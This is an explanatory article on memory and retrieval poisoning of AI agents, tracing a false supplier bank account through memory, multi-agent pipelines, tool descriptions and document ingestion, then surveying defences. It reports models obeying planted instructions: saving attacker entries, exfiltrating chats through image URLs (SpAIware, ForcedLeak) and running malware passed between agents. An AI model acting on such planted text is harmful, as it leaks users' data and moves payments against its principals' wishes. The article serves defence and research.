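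Suppose the purchasing assistant has a long-term memory. On Monday an employee asks it to compare quotes for the forty chairs. It reads the supplier's PDF, which falsely states that the supplier has a new bank account. The assistant's integrity level falls to 1, which is too low to send an order. Afterwards, the application has the model summarise the session for later use. The summary lists the new account number as the supplier's but omits that it came only from the PDF.

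On Thursday the employee opens a new conversation and asks the assistant to place the order. The application loads the saved notes alongside the operator's instructions.

| Text in Thursday's context | Level the application assumes | Level under the low-water-mark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | 3 | 3 |
| Employee's request | 3 | 3 |
| Internal policies | 2 | 2 |
| Saved note about the bank account | 3 | 1 |
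| Whole context | 2 | 1 |

An order requires level 2, so the application blocks it on Monday but allows it on Thursday, with the false account number in it, even though nobody endorsed the note in between. Starting a new conversation would remove the untrusted text in a system without memory, but here it removes only the record that the text was untrusted. Spotlighting doesn't help either, because the model summarizes the document in its own words and leaves out the marks the application added.

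A summary can also make one party's claim look like agreement between several sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes how summarising merges many entries with known sources into one statement with no known source. If the supplier repeats the account number in a quote, an invoice and a delivery note, the summary may present it as an established fact.

### How text gets into memory

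*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes four ways an agent saves something. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember a fact, or a standing rule from its developer to save whatever seems relevant. It may save a summary when the application shortens a long conversation (*compaction*). Or it may turn a task it has just finished into a procedure to reuse next time. Agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and saving it.

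An attacker can partly control when an application compacts, or summarizes, a conversation. Compaction starts when the conversation approaches a length limit, so an attacker can pad a document until reading it triggers the summary while the planted text is still in the context. A saved procedure that contains an attacker's step can get worse with use, because some agents treat every run that ends without an error as evidence that the procedure works and build later versions around that step.

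### SpAIware

The best-documented case is Johann Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory, which he published on Embrace The Red in September 2024 as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. ChatGPT can save details about a user without being asked, and according to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, the application sends the saved memories to the model with each conversation.

In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contains planted instructions. ChatGPT follows them and uses its memory tool to save a new entry. The entry is an instruction to include an image from the attacker's server in every reply and to put the user's messages in the image's address. When the user starts a new conversation about something else, ChatGPT loads the entry with the user's other memories and adds the image to its reply. The ChatGPT app for Mac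 fetches the image to display it, which sends the user's messages to the attacker. This continues in every later conversation, even if the user never visits the page again, and the image can be invisible.

Rehberger had reported the image leak in April 2023. OpenAI added a check on links that December, but only in the web version. The Mac and Android apps came out the following year without effective protection. When he reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent the full demonstration in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

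The fix stopped the app from leaking data through images, but according to Embrace The Red, an untrusted page could still write to memory at the time. An attacker could therefore still have planted a false preference or fact. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the attack to the memory write, when third-party text entered a store that ChatGPT treats as a reliable record of what the user wants.

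### What the experiments measure

Early research gave the attacker more access than Rehberger had. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory, while MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that MINJA claimed success rates of over 95% for getting a record into memory and over 70% for the whole attack on most datasets, but argues that the tests largely used idealised conditions.

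Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, limited the attacker to a document that the user gives the assistant. The attacker can't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. An attack then has to get through three stages:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, given saved) × P(used, given retrieved)

The team used one language model to write a reusable template for the planted text and another to criticise its failures. They could also reword the false memory to resemble questions the user might ask later, much as an attacker rewords a poisoned passage so that a search program returns it.

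The table covers assistants that manage their own memory. The last column is for agents doing a task related to the false memory, after the system had retrieved it.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Used the memory in a related agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
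| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The last column is not the success rate of the whole attack. With all three stages combined, false instructions about actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The stages need separate figures because a model's results can differ widely between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved such an instruction, but once the memory was in its context, it followed the instruction in 60% of related tasks.

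Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them planted the memory on each. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result is good evidence that the weakness exists in the products but a poor estimate of how often a new attack would succeed. Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped some models more than others. The best-optimised warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences from 95% to 6%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it again to 65%. With the same warning, Claude and Gemini stayed at zero even against the adapted attack.

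The design of an agent's memory can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saves more freely and copies its memories into the operator's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it chooses to search for them. HERMES saved the attacker's content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Of the saved entries, 65% affected a later session on HERMES, compared with 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

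The difference was just as large for planted text that contained only a plausible false fact, such as a made-up company procedure. HERMES saved it 65% of the time and OpenClaw 8%. PromptArmor, the best of the four prompt-injection detectors tested, caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording or structure but only 43% of those without, like this one. These rates come from one model. In the email, Slack and web tests, the application also labelled the attacker's text as untrusted, which not every real product would do.

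### How common are real memory attacks?

Dash and colleagues mention real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports of web pages that plant lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory. Neither paper reports how many people were affected or how often attackers try, so we can't use them to estimate how common the attacks are.

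The delay also makes these attacks especially hard to notice. A user whose assistant recommends a supplier in March has little reason to connect the recommendation with a web page the assistant read in January.

### When one agent passes text to another

Suppose the company splits its assistant in two. A research agent reads quotes and web pages, and a payment agent with access to the bank account reads only the research agent's messages. The payment agent never opens an outsider's document, but if it trusts every message from the research agent, it will also trust the false account number when the research agent passes it on. The attacker doesn't need access to the connection between the two agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a compromised agent passes the planted text along in its ordinary output.

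Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term *trust inheritance* for one component accepting another's output without checking it independently. The paper lists 41 patterns in which something a model inferred at one stage gains authority at a later one. Its tests, run on a handful of models in August and September 2025, used only text, and the models' output wasn't connected to any tools. The results are evidence that a model will turn an unverified inference into a plan, but they can't show how often a real pipeline would carry out that plan.

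In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models from mid-2025 as agents connected to tools. They used a document containing hidden instructions to run malware. When a single agent read the document, 15 of the 18 ran the malware at least once. When one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it, all 18 did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models refused the command when it came from the document but ran it when it came from another agent.

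These figures count models that failed at least once in up to 18 attempts, so 18 out of 18 models does not mean that every attempt succeeded. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so its obedience may result partly from that role rather than from a general tendency of models to trust other models. Many real systems assign roles in the same way, however, so the weakness would still matter in practice.

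*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports much lower success rates, measured per attempt: 31% for attacks passed from one agent to another, and 28% for attacks that spread through the agent coordinating the others.

Adding an agent to check the others' work may not help if the checker reads the same text. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), four agents worked in sequence, and an attacker planted a forged approval in a retrieved document. In one condition the attack fooled the checking agent every time, but a separate authorisation check blocked every unsafe action. A payment system could add a similar check by looking for a real approval in its own records, regardless of what the research agent reports.

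### Tool descriptions are inputs too

An agent reads the descriptions of its tools before it opens any document. Each description gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments so that the model can choose between tools. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), under which the server that runs a tool also supplies its description. Whoever controls that server can therefore write to the context of every agent that connects to it. A doctored description of a price-comparison tool could steer the purchasing assistant towards one supplier before it reads any quotes.

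Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, therefore puts tool descriptions at the bottom of a five-level ordering:

tool descriptions < untrusted tool results < trusted tool results < user's request < system instructions

The ordering is a definition rather than a finding, and Chinaei justifies it on the grounds that a malicious server may have altered the description. A company could reasonably give a higher rank to the description of a tool it wrote itself, and checks on a tool's publisher might justify a higher rank for other descriptions.

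Tool descriptions rank lowest in this ordering, and every agent reads them at the start. The simplest label, the minimum trust level over the whole context, would therefore give every agent the lowest level before it had done anything. Chinaei's system, ARM, instead keeps a graph of which data influenced each later tool call.

The same graph records refusals. If a security rule stops an agent from reading a file, the agent may still learn that the file exists, and could then tell an outsider by email. No data came from the file, so an ordinary label would not mark the email as suspect. ARM treats the next tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it. This blocked the attack in Chinaei's test, though the evaluation covered only three scenarios.

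### Keeping the label attached

Saving the label with the note would prevent Thursday's mistake. The summary of the supplier's PDF would enter memory at level 1, return to the context at level 1, and stop the order as the PDF did. A message from the research agent would carry the level of what that agent had read. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, applies this rule to everything derived from stored text. It also has to handle restored backups, which could bring back an entry the company had already withdrawn.

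Tracking labels within a single session isn't enough when untrusted content is stored for later sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that Fides, Costa and colleagues' system, erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* instead attaches labels to the memory entries. *PerMIT* (2026) keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. Before an entry planted in one session can reach a tool in the next, the user has to see its exact text and accept it for that tool.

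*Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, already recommends recording the origin of every memory write. The difficulty is deciding how a system should then treat content recorded as untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting everything derived from untrusted text would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. It also notes that a tamper-evident memory can reveal that someone changed an entry, but not that the entry was harmful from the start.

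### SPA, a design that keeps labels between sessions

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system built around a case much like the purchasing assistant's. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch a supplier's invoice and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

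SPA first gives each request to a planning model, which receives no documents. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, using a language with only six kinds of step. A checking program then calculates a label for every value in the plan. As in RTBAS, each label has a confidentiality part and an integrity part, and the program joins both parts when a step combines several values. If the plan passes, an ordinary program carries it out exactly as written.

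On Monday, a second model with no tools extracts the account number from the invoice, and the number gets the invoice's low integrity label. SPA then stores the number, its label and a short description of it. The planning model wrote the description before anything opened the invoice, so the attacker could not influence it.

On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description, which is enough to write a plan that retrieves the details and pays. The planted instruction never reaches the model. When the checking program reaches the retrieval step, it restores Monday's label. The payment tool requires a higher integrity level, so the program rejects the plan before any money moves. It would also reject the plan if the account number were genuine.

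Girrens and Wang measured the effect of this strictness by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests and running them with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

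With the stored values hidden and label checks on, later requests still retrieved the right earlier result about 90% of the time when it existed. But the label checks stopped about 45% of runs, mainly because the task required the agent to act on outside information, as paying any invoice does.

Attack success was already below 1% without the checks, so the experiment gives almost no evidence of how much protection the checks add. Girrens and Wang write in one sentence that the checks cut attack success by 25 to 35 percentage points on some tasks, but their own tables rule this out. They acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests delayed poisoning. A better test would plant a false account number on Monday and ask for payment on Tuesday. The case for the labels therefore depends on the logic of the design and on the company having assigned the levels correctly.

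The paper suggests several ways to recover some of the lost tasks, such as labeling each field of an invoice separately or requiring high integrity only for the arguments that matter. For example, the payment tool might accept a reference number at level 1 but refuse an account number until someone has checked it against the signed contract.

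## How can documents be vetted before they reach the retrieval index?

The company can check a supplier's PDF once, when it arrives, before any employee's question can retrieve it. *Ingestion* turns an incoming file into passages in the search index. In the purchasing example it ran automatically, so any file a supplier put in the shared folder became searchable. In *RAG security*, Schneider (2026) describes teams that spend hours filtering users' questions and then accept the documents unchecked as "all internal data". He sells security assessments of such systems, but his description fits the shared folder well.

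### The supplier's PDF in a guarded process

Suppose the company moves the upload folder outside the indexed area, so that each new PDF stays there until it passes several checks.

The company first identifies each document's source. Each supplier uploads through its own login, and the ingestion program records the account, the time and a fingerprint of the file. An emailed PDF with the supplier's logo would be much weaker evidence of who sent it, since anyone can copy a logo.

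The program then checks which collection this account may write to, which requires no judgement about the text. A supplier may add to the quotes but not to the policies or the finance records. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends separating collections, mainly so that one group of users can't read another's data. Separation also limits the reach of forgeries. If the assistant looks up bank details only in the finance collection, a false notice among the quotes can't reach the model on that question, however well it would have ranked.

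Next, the program should extract only the text a human reader would see. For white text on a white background, OWASP advises using extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. Detection matters most, because a program that only ignored formatting would turn the white text into ordinary text and pass it on. One way to detect hidden text is to make an image of each page, run character recognition on it, and compare the result with the text stored in the file. Words that appear only in the stored text are probably invisible to a reader.

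A scanner then looks for known injection phrases, and a classifier such as PromptGuard looks for less obvious ones. Neither would catch a false bank account number, so the program can also compare any account number in the PDF with the supplier's entry in the finance records. If they differ, it quarantines the PDF in a store that the search program cannot reach.

A buyer reviews the file before it enters the index. The buyer should read the extracted text, because the model will receive that text and not the page as it looks on screen. If the buyer approves the text, the program signs it, splits it into passages and attaches the label, the supplier's name, the reviewer's name and a version number to each passage. Every passage needs these details because the search program returns passages without the rest of the file.

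Approval doesn't have to raise the PDF above level 1. The buyer may have checked only that it has no hidden text and that the bank details match. Those checks make it fit to search, but whether a particular task may rely on it for more than that is a separate decision.

The company also keeps old versions. If it learns in March that a January quote was forged, it can withdraw the quote's passages and restore the ones they replaced. It must then find anything that people or agents copied from the quote, such as a summary in the assistant's memory. This is much easier if each copy records its source.

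### What a signature proves

A digital signature starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If m is the text and h is the hash function, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature σ:

σ = Sign(private key, h(m))

Anyone with the matching public key can then check it:

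Verify(public key, h(m), σ) = valid or invalid

A hash alone reveals accidental damage, but an intruder who can replace both the file and its stored hash can hide a change. A digital signature prevents this because the intruder can't sign the altered file without the private key.

A valid signature on the supplier's PDF shows that someone with the supplier's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the account number is right. A dishonest supplier can sign a false quote, and if an intruder added the hidden line to the file on the supplier's computer before the supplier signed it, the signature covers that line too. A quote's signature also stays valid after its prices expire.

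A *provenance record* adds the history of the text, including who created it, who changed it and which programs processed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever makes a revision should sign it. *Content credentials*, a kind of signed provenance record attached to a media file, help a reader judge where the content came from, but the agencies quote a warning that they can't establish whether it is "true".

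The supplier's signature covers the PDF but not the passages that a program extracts from it for the index, and the assistant reads those passages. Unless the company also signs the passages and the system checks those signatures at retrieval, an intruder with access to the index could change the account number there without invalidating any signature on the original file.

### How outside text gets an internal label

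Suppose an employee pastes two paragraphs of an email from the supplier, announcing a new bank account, into the company wiki. The ingestion program collects the page that night. The page's history correctly lists the employee as the editor, and the company gives all wiki pages level 2. The supplier's text has therefore moved from level 1 to level 2 without anyone deciding to trust it. This happened without a forged record, because the company's rule assigns levels by where text is stored rather than by who wrote it.

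Software can make the same mistake without an employee's help. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which draws on a white paper by Noma Security, describes an attack called ForcedLeak. An outsider plants instructions in a public enquiry form, and Salesforce's software saves the entry as a record in a company's customer database. When an employee asks Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent treats the instructions as authoritative, looks up sensitive records and sends them out in the URL of an image.

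Schneider describes a similar flaw in Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's chat messages. In August 2024, researchers showed that someone could post instructions in a public channel and Slack AI might retrieve them while answering a colleague's question. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, which was all that distinguished an internal message from an external one. Slack patched the flaw the day it acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

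When software moves text, it can move the trust label with it. Text from a public form's free-text field should enter the customer database at level 0 and stay at that level. Pasted text is harder to handle because a clipboard normally keeps no trust label. A wiki could offer a marked block for outside quotations, but employees would have to use it, and someone who rewrites the supplier's claim in their own words leaves no trace of its origin.

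The company could treat the whole wiki as level 1, but it would then have to distrust everything its own staff have written there. Or it could leave the wiki at level 2 and take account numbers and spending limits only from collections that very few people can edit. The second option seems better to me than it may first appear, because an assistant needs only a few facts to be that reliable.

### What official and community guidance asks for

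The NSA produced the 2025 guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Most of the guidance's detail concerns training data, while OWASP's entry deals directly with retrieval.

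| Stage | NSA and partners | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Use authoritative sources where possible | Accept data only from trusted, verified sources |
| Before entry | Look for malicious or inaccurate material, and don't store suspicious data | Validate every document and look for hidden text |
| In storage | Keep a signed ledger and check hashes | Separate collections by user group, and tag and classify the data |
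| Afterwards | Sign each revision and reassess the risks | Audit the collection and keep unalterable logs of what the system retrieves |

The agencies' example of expired domains in training data applies equally to retrieval. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what is later downloaded from it. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of these domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. A company that keeps crawling a website after approving it runs the same risk if someone else later buys the domain. Comparing hashes would reveal the new text, but ordinary pages change constantly, so every edit would send the page back for review. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for such checks not to use web-crawled data until some trust infrastructure exists.

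The newer guidance changes little for documents. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists vector and embedding weaknesses among the 2026 risks, and the security company Invicti reports that the entry fell from eighth to ninth with its scope unchanged. The NSA's May 2026 information sheet addresses tool servers, and according to CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments*, it cites weak authentication, missing audit trails and insufficient approval controls.

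### Do automatic filters catch planted documents?

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A filter can reject passages whose perplexity is above some limit. The filter should work against an attacker who swaps words one at a time to raise a passage's similarity score, because the result often reads like gibberish. It should do little against the one-document attacks, because a language model writes their false passages and they read smoothly. A low limit would also reject legitimate files that are hard to predict, such as a supplier's list of part numbers.

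Duplicate checks compare hashes to find identical files, or compare wording to find near copies. They could catch an attacker who uploads the same notice five times. But they miss an attacker who plants a single document, and they can flag legitimate invoices from one supplier because the wording is so similar. The NSA and its partners also recommend removing duplicates, but their reason is that repeated data can skew a model's training.

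The published evidence on such filters is discouraging, though little of it covers checks made as documents enter the index. Schneider notes that the PoisonedRAG team tested several defences and found them inadequate. Xu and colleagues conclude that fluent planted text weakens filters that look for anomalies, and they found few defences tested against an attacker who knew about them. They recommend relying more on where a passage came from and how it affects answers. Of the defence papers they classified, only two, D-RAG and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, deal mainly with admission and provenance, and another two deal mainly with tracing.

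### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Tracing starts with the log of passages the model read. If an employee reports a wrong account number, the company can look up the five passages behind that answer, find the false one and follow its provenance record to the account that uploaded it. The company can then withdraw that account's other files and find every answer that used them. A person can do this without special software, but only after someone notices that the answer is wrong.

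*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program designed to find the planted answer before anyone suspects it. TRACE runs after retrieval and before the model replies. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's chance of beginning its reply with the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:".

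influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) ‖

Here xᵢ is the vector that represents the token, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to that vector. A large value means a small change to the token would change the probability a lot. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in enough passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of those phrases in place of y, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur. If several planted passages all give the same false account number, TRACE should output that number, and the company can search the corpus for it.

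Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models, with five PoisonedRAG texts and five retrieved passages per question. It detected more than 90% of attacks on nearly every model at a sensitive setting, and kept false alarms below 10% at a stricter one. Because these results come from different settings, a company could not get both at once. At a middle setting, which the team examined on three of the models, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

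False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. If ten of every 10,000 questions retrieved planted passages, TRACE at its middle setting would catch about nine and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues make the same point in general terms and recommend TRACE as a first screen, with a further check on its alarms.

Agreement among clean passages can also trigger it. The team assembled 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. A well-kept finance collection would contain similar agreement, because a contract, an invoice and a supplier record would all give the same account number.

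TRACE's greatest weakness is that it depends on repetition. Chen and colleagues say they have not validated it against attacks that plant only one document. They argue that an attacker who plants fewer documents succeeds less often, but CorruptRAG usually succeeded with just one. TRACE also needs a model's internal gradients, which a company that rents its model over the internet usually can't get.

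An earlier tool, RAGForensics, starts with an answer that someone already suspects and asks a language model which passages are responsible. Chen and colleagues built their own version of it and report that it detected 85% to 99% of attacks, compared with 95% to 100% for TRACE at its sensitive setting. The comparison covers only detection and speed, so it doesn't show which tool raises fewer false alarms.

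### Tool servers with no known publisher

A company may not know who wrote the tool descriptions that its agent reads. The vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox could find a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a public store of JavaScript code. Ox also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't verify which code is running.

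These figures come from a company that profits from concern about the problem, and the article doesn't make clear which servers they cover. It also says 82% were malicious from the first version Ox observed. That must be a share of the servers Ox had already flagged, since otherwise four in five MCP servers would be malicious. If the 70% and 67% describe flagged servers too, they are a poor guide to ordinary servers.

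Another vendor, Island, found similarly weak evidence of ownership. SecurityBrief US reports that 92% of packages with an identifiable owner had no sign of a verified organisation behind them. It calls this a limited proxy, because verification confirms control of a domain without a security review.

MCP marketplaces often don't vet submissions either. OX Security reports that nine of eleven accepted its malicious test server without review. OX also analyzed 15,465 listed servers and found expired domains, which pose the same danger as expired addresses in a training set (The Hacker News, *Welcome to the Jungle*, 2026).

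A company can treat a tool description like a document by approving one version, storing its hash and refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. Help Net Security points out that some setups fetch the newest version of a server every time the agent loads. The company can prevent this by keeping any server it runs itself on one version. If the publisher hosts the server, the company can still compare the tool's description with the approved one, but the publisher could change the code behind it without the company noticing.

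### The cost of a strict corpus

Suppose the company receives 400 new or changed documents a week and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. The reviews take about 67 hours, so with one reviewer working 40 hours, the queue grows by 160 documents a week. A quote valid for two weeks could expire before anyone reads it.

Delays in vetting also cause wrong answers. While a new spending limit waits for approval, the assistant will keep citing the old one from a properly signed and reviewed policy. Delays also keep the corpus smaller, which may make a forgery that passes review more effective because fewer genuine documents compete with it.

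The company can reduce the burden of vetting by matching the checks to what each document can affect. Canteen menus and product brochures could enter the index after an automatic scan, with a low-trust label that lets the assistant use them to answer questions but not to spend money. Files that change bank details, spending limits or the list of approved suppliers would wait for a person to review them. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless files is likely to read the next one faster. If only 20 of the week's 400 documents can affect payments, the reviewer could spend an hour on each and still have half the week left.

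## Can agreement among several sources protect an answer from a bad one?

Some forged documents will pass any review. If the false notice about the supplier's new bank account gets into the index, the purchasing assistant may still give the correct account number if other passages contain that number and the notice can't outweigh them. The minimum rule would still assign the answer the notice's low trust level, but a system that counts votes among its sources can prevent any single input from changing the answer.

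### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which are things a whole community shares, such as flood protection. They traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule the smallest contribution sets the amount, and under a best-shot rule the largest one does. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three cases to the reliability of systems. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n people, reliability depends on

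total effort: x₁ + … + xₙ
weakest link: min(x₁, …, xₙ)
best shot: max(x₁, …, xₙ)

The purchasing company could have all three kinds of system. If several scanners inspect each upload and any of them can reject it, the company has a best-shot system and is about as safe as its best scanner. An assistant that reads all its retrieved passages in one context is a weakest-link system, since one bad passage can change how the model treats the rest. If the assistant instead gets a separate answer from each passage and counts them, it is closer to total effort. Each good passage adds a vote, and enough of them can outweigh a bad one. The match isn't exact, because votes beyond a safe majority don't make the answer any more correct.

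### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which uses a method the paper calls isolate-then-aggregate. The system divides the retrieved passages into non-overlapping groups of one or more passages. The model answers the question once for each group, with only that group's text as context. A separate procedure then combines the answers.

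Isolation removes much of the advantage attackers get from clever wording. A CorruptRAG document, for example, is written to discredit the genuine passages, but under RobustRAG the model never reads it alongside passages from other groups, so it can change only its own group's vote, however persuasive it is.

Combining the answers is difficult because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In the paper's example, "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all valid replies to a question about the highest mountain. A program that compared the replies letter by letter would count three different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for this, one that compares keywords across the replies and one that combines the model's predictions while it writes the final answer.

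RobustRAG's extra model calls slow it down. When Quan and colleagues reran it on Natural Questions with ten passages per question, it took about 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.5 seconds for a system with no defence.

### How many bad passages can a vote survive?

A simple vote shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the supplier's bank account and answers from each one separately. Let h be the number of clean passages that support the right answer and w the number that support a wrong one, perhaps because of a typo. The others don't answer the question.

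Now let an attacker replace m passages. The worst choice for the company is m of the h supporters, with every replacement voting for the same wrong answer as the w mistaken passages. Each replacement then costs the right answer a vote and gives one to its rival, so the right answer wins as long as

h − m > w + m, or m < (h − w) / 2

With h = 7 and w = 1, the vote starts at 7 to 1 for the right answer. One replacement makes it 6 to 2, and two make it 5 to 3. A third ties it at 4 to 4, so the right answer is safe against two replacements but not three.

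This argument holds whatever the attacker writes, because the model reads each passage separately and the other passages therefore produce the same answers as before. A guarantee of this kind is called *certified robustness*. Most other defences have only test results, which show that the attacks somebody tried didn't work. RobustRAG came with procedures for certifying individual questions, and Quan and colleagues describe its guarantee as covering even an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, as long as the number of malicious documents stays within the bound. The guarantee doesn't help with questions where the clean passages had too small a lead.

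In a live system the company doesn't know which passages are clean, but it can apply the same inequality to the votes it sees. If the leading answer has a votes, the next has b, and a − m > b + m, then changing the contents of any m passages would not have changed the winning answer. If the lead is smaller, the assistant can refer the question to a person.

This also gives a less severe trust label than the minimum. If changing any m passages would leave the result the same, an attacker who controls only the m least trusted passages can't change the answer. The answer can therefore take the next label up:

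label(answer) = the (m + 1)th lowest label among the passages

With m = 0, this is the minimum rule. Suppose the ten passages have levels 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, where the 0 is a web page and the 1 is the supplier's PDF. If changing any two passages can't change the result of the vote, the answer gets the third-lowest label, which is 2, even though the assistant consulted both doubtful documents. If two of the ten passages are supplier PDFs, the third-lowest label is 1, so the answer gets a 1.

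### RAGDefender: removing passages that are too alike

In November 2025, Kim and colleagues published RAGDefender, a method meant to remove planted passages before the model reads anything. Attackers who plant several texts for one question tend to write near copies, and the method relies on this. On MS-MARCO, the average similarity between planted passages was 0.976, compared with 0.309 between clean ones.

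RAGDefender first estimates the number of planted passages, N. For a question that one passage can answer, it splits the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity and finds the five most heavily weighted words in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it assumes the larger group is planted. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller group is. For a question that needs several passages, it counts those whose mean and median similarity to the rest are both above the overall figures. In both cases, it uses only the count N in the next step, where it lists the most similar pairs of passages and removes the N passages that feature most strongly in those pairs. RAGDefender doesn't need a language model for any of this, so it took about 0.8 seconds per question in Kim and colleagues' tests, compared with an average of 9.6 seconds for RobustRAG.

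The tests used far more planted passages than most attack papers do. On Natural Questions, each question had five clean passages and up to 30 planted ones. The figures below are for 20 planted passages written by the PoisonedRAG method. Discern-and-Answer is an older defence that trains a model to spot conflicts between passages. It uses its own answering model, while the other two used GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers |
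|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 84% | 18% |
| Discern-and-Answer | 31% | 25% |
| RAGDefender | 3% | 73% |

The vote bound predicts RobustRAG's failure. Only one of the five clean passages held the answer, so the correct answer had one supporting passage against 20 opposing ones. The comparison shows that RAGDefender can cope with planted passages in numbers that would defeat any vote, but not which defence is better when there are few. In a smaller test on HotpotQA with a single planted passage, which had no near copies to help RAGDefender detect it, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time.

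How well a defense works also depends on the system around it. Kim and colleagues added RAGDefender to three published RAG designs and planted six passages for every clean one. Average attack success fell from 64% to 13% on one design and from 74% to 19% on another, but only from 90% to 62% on the third, BlendedRAG.

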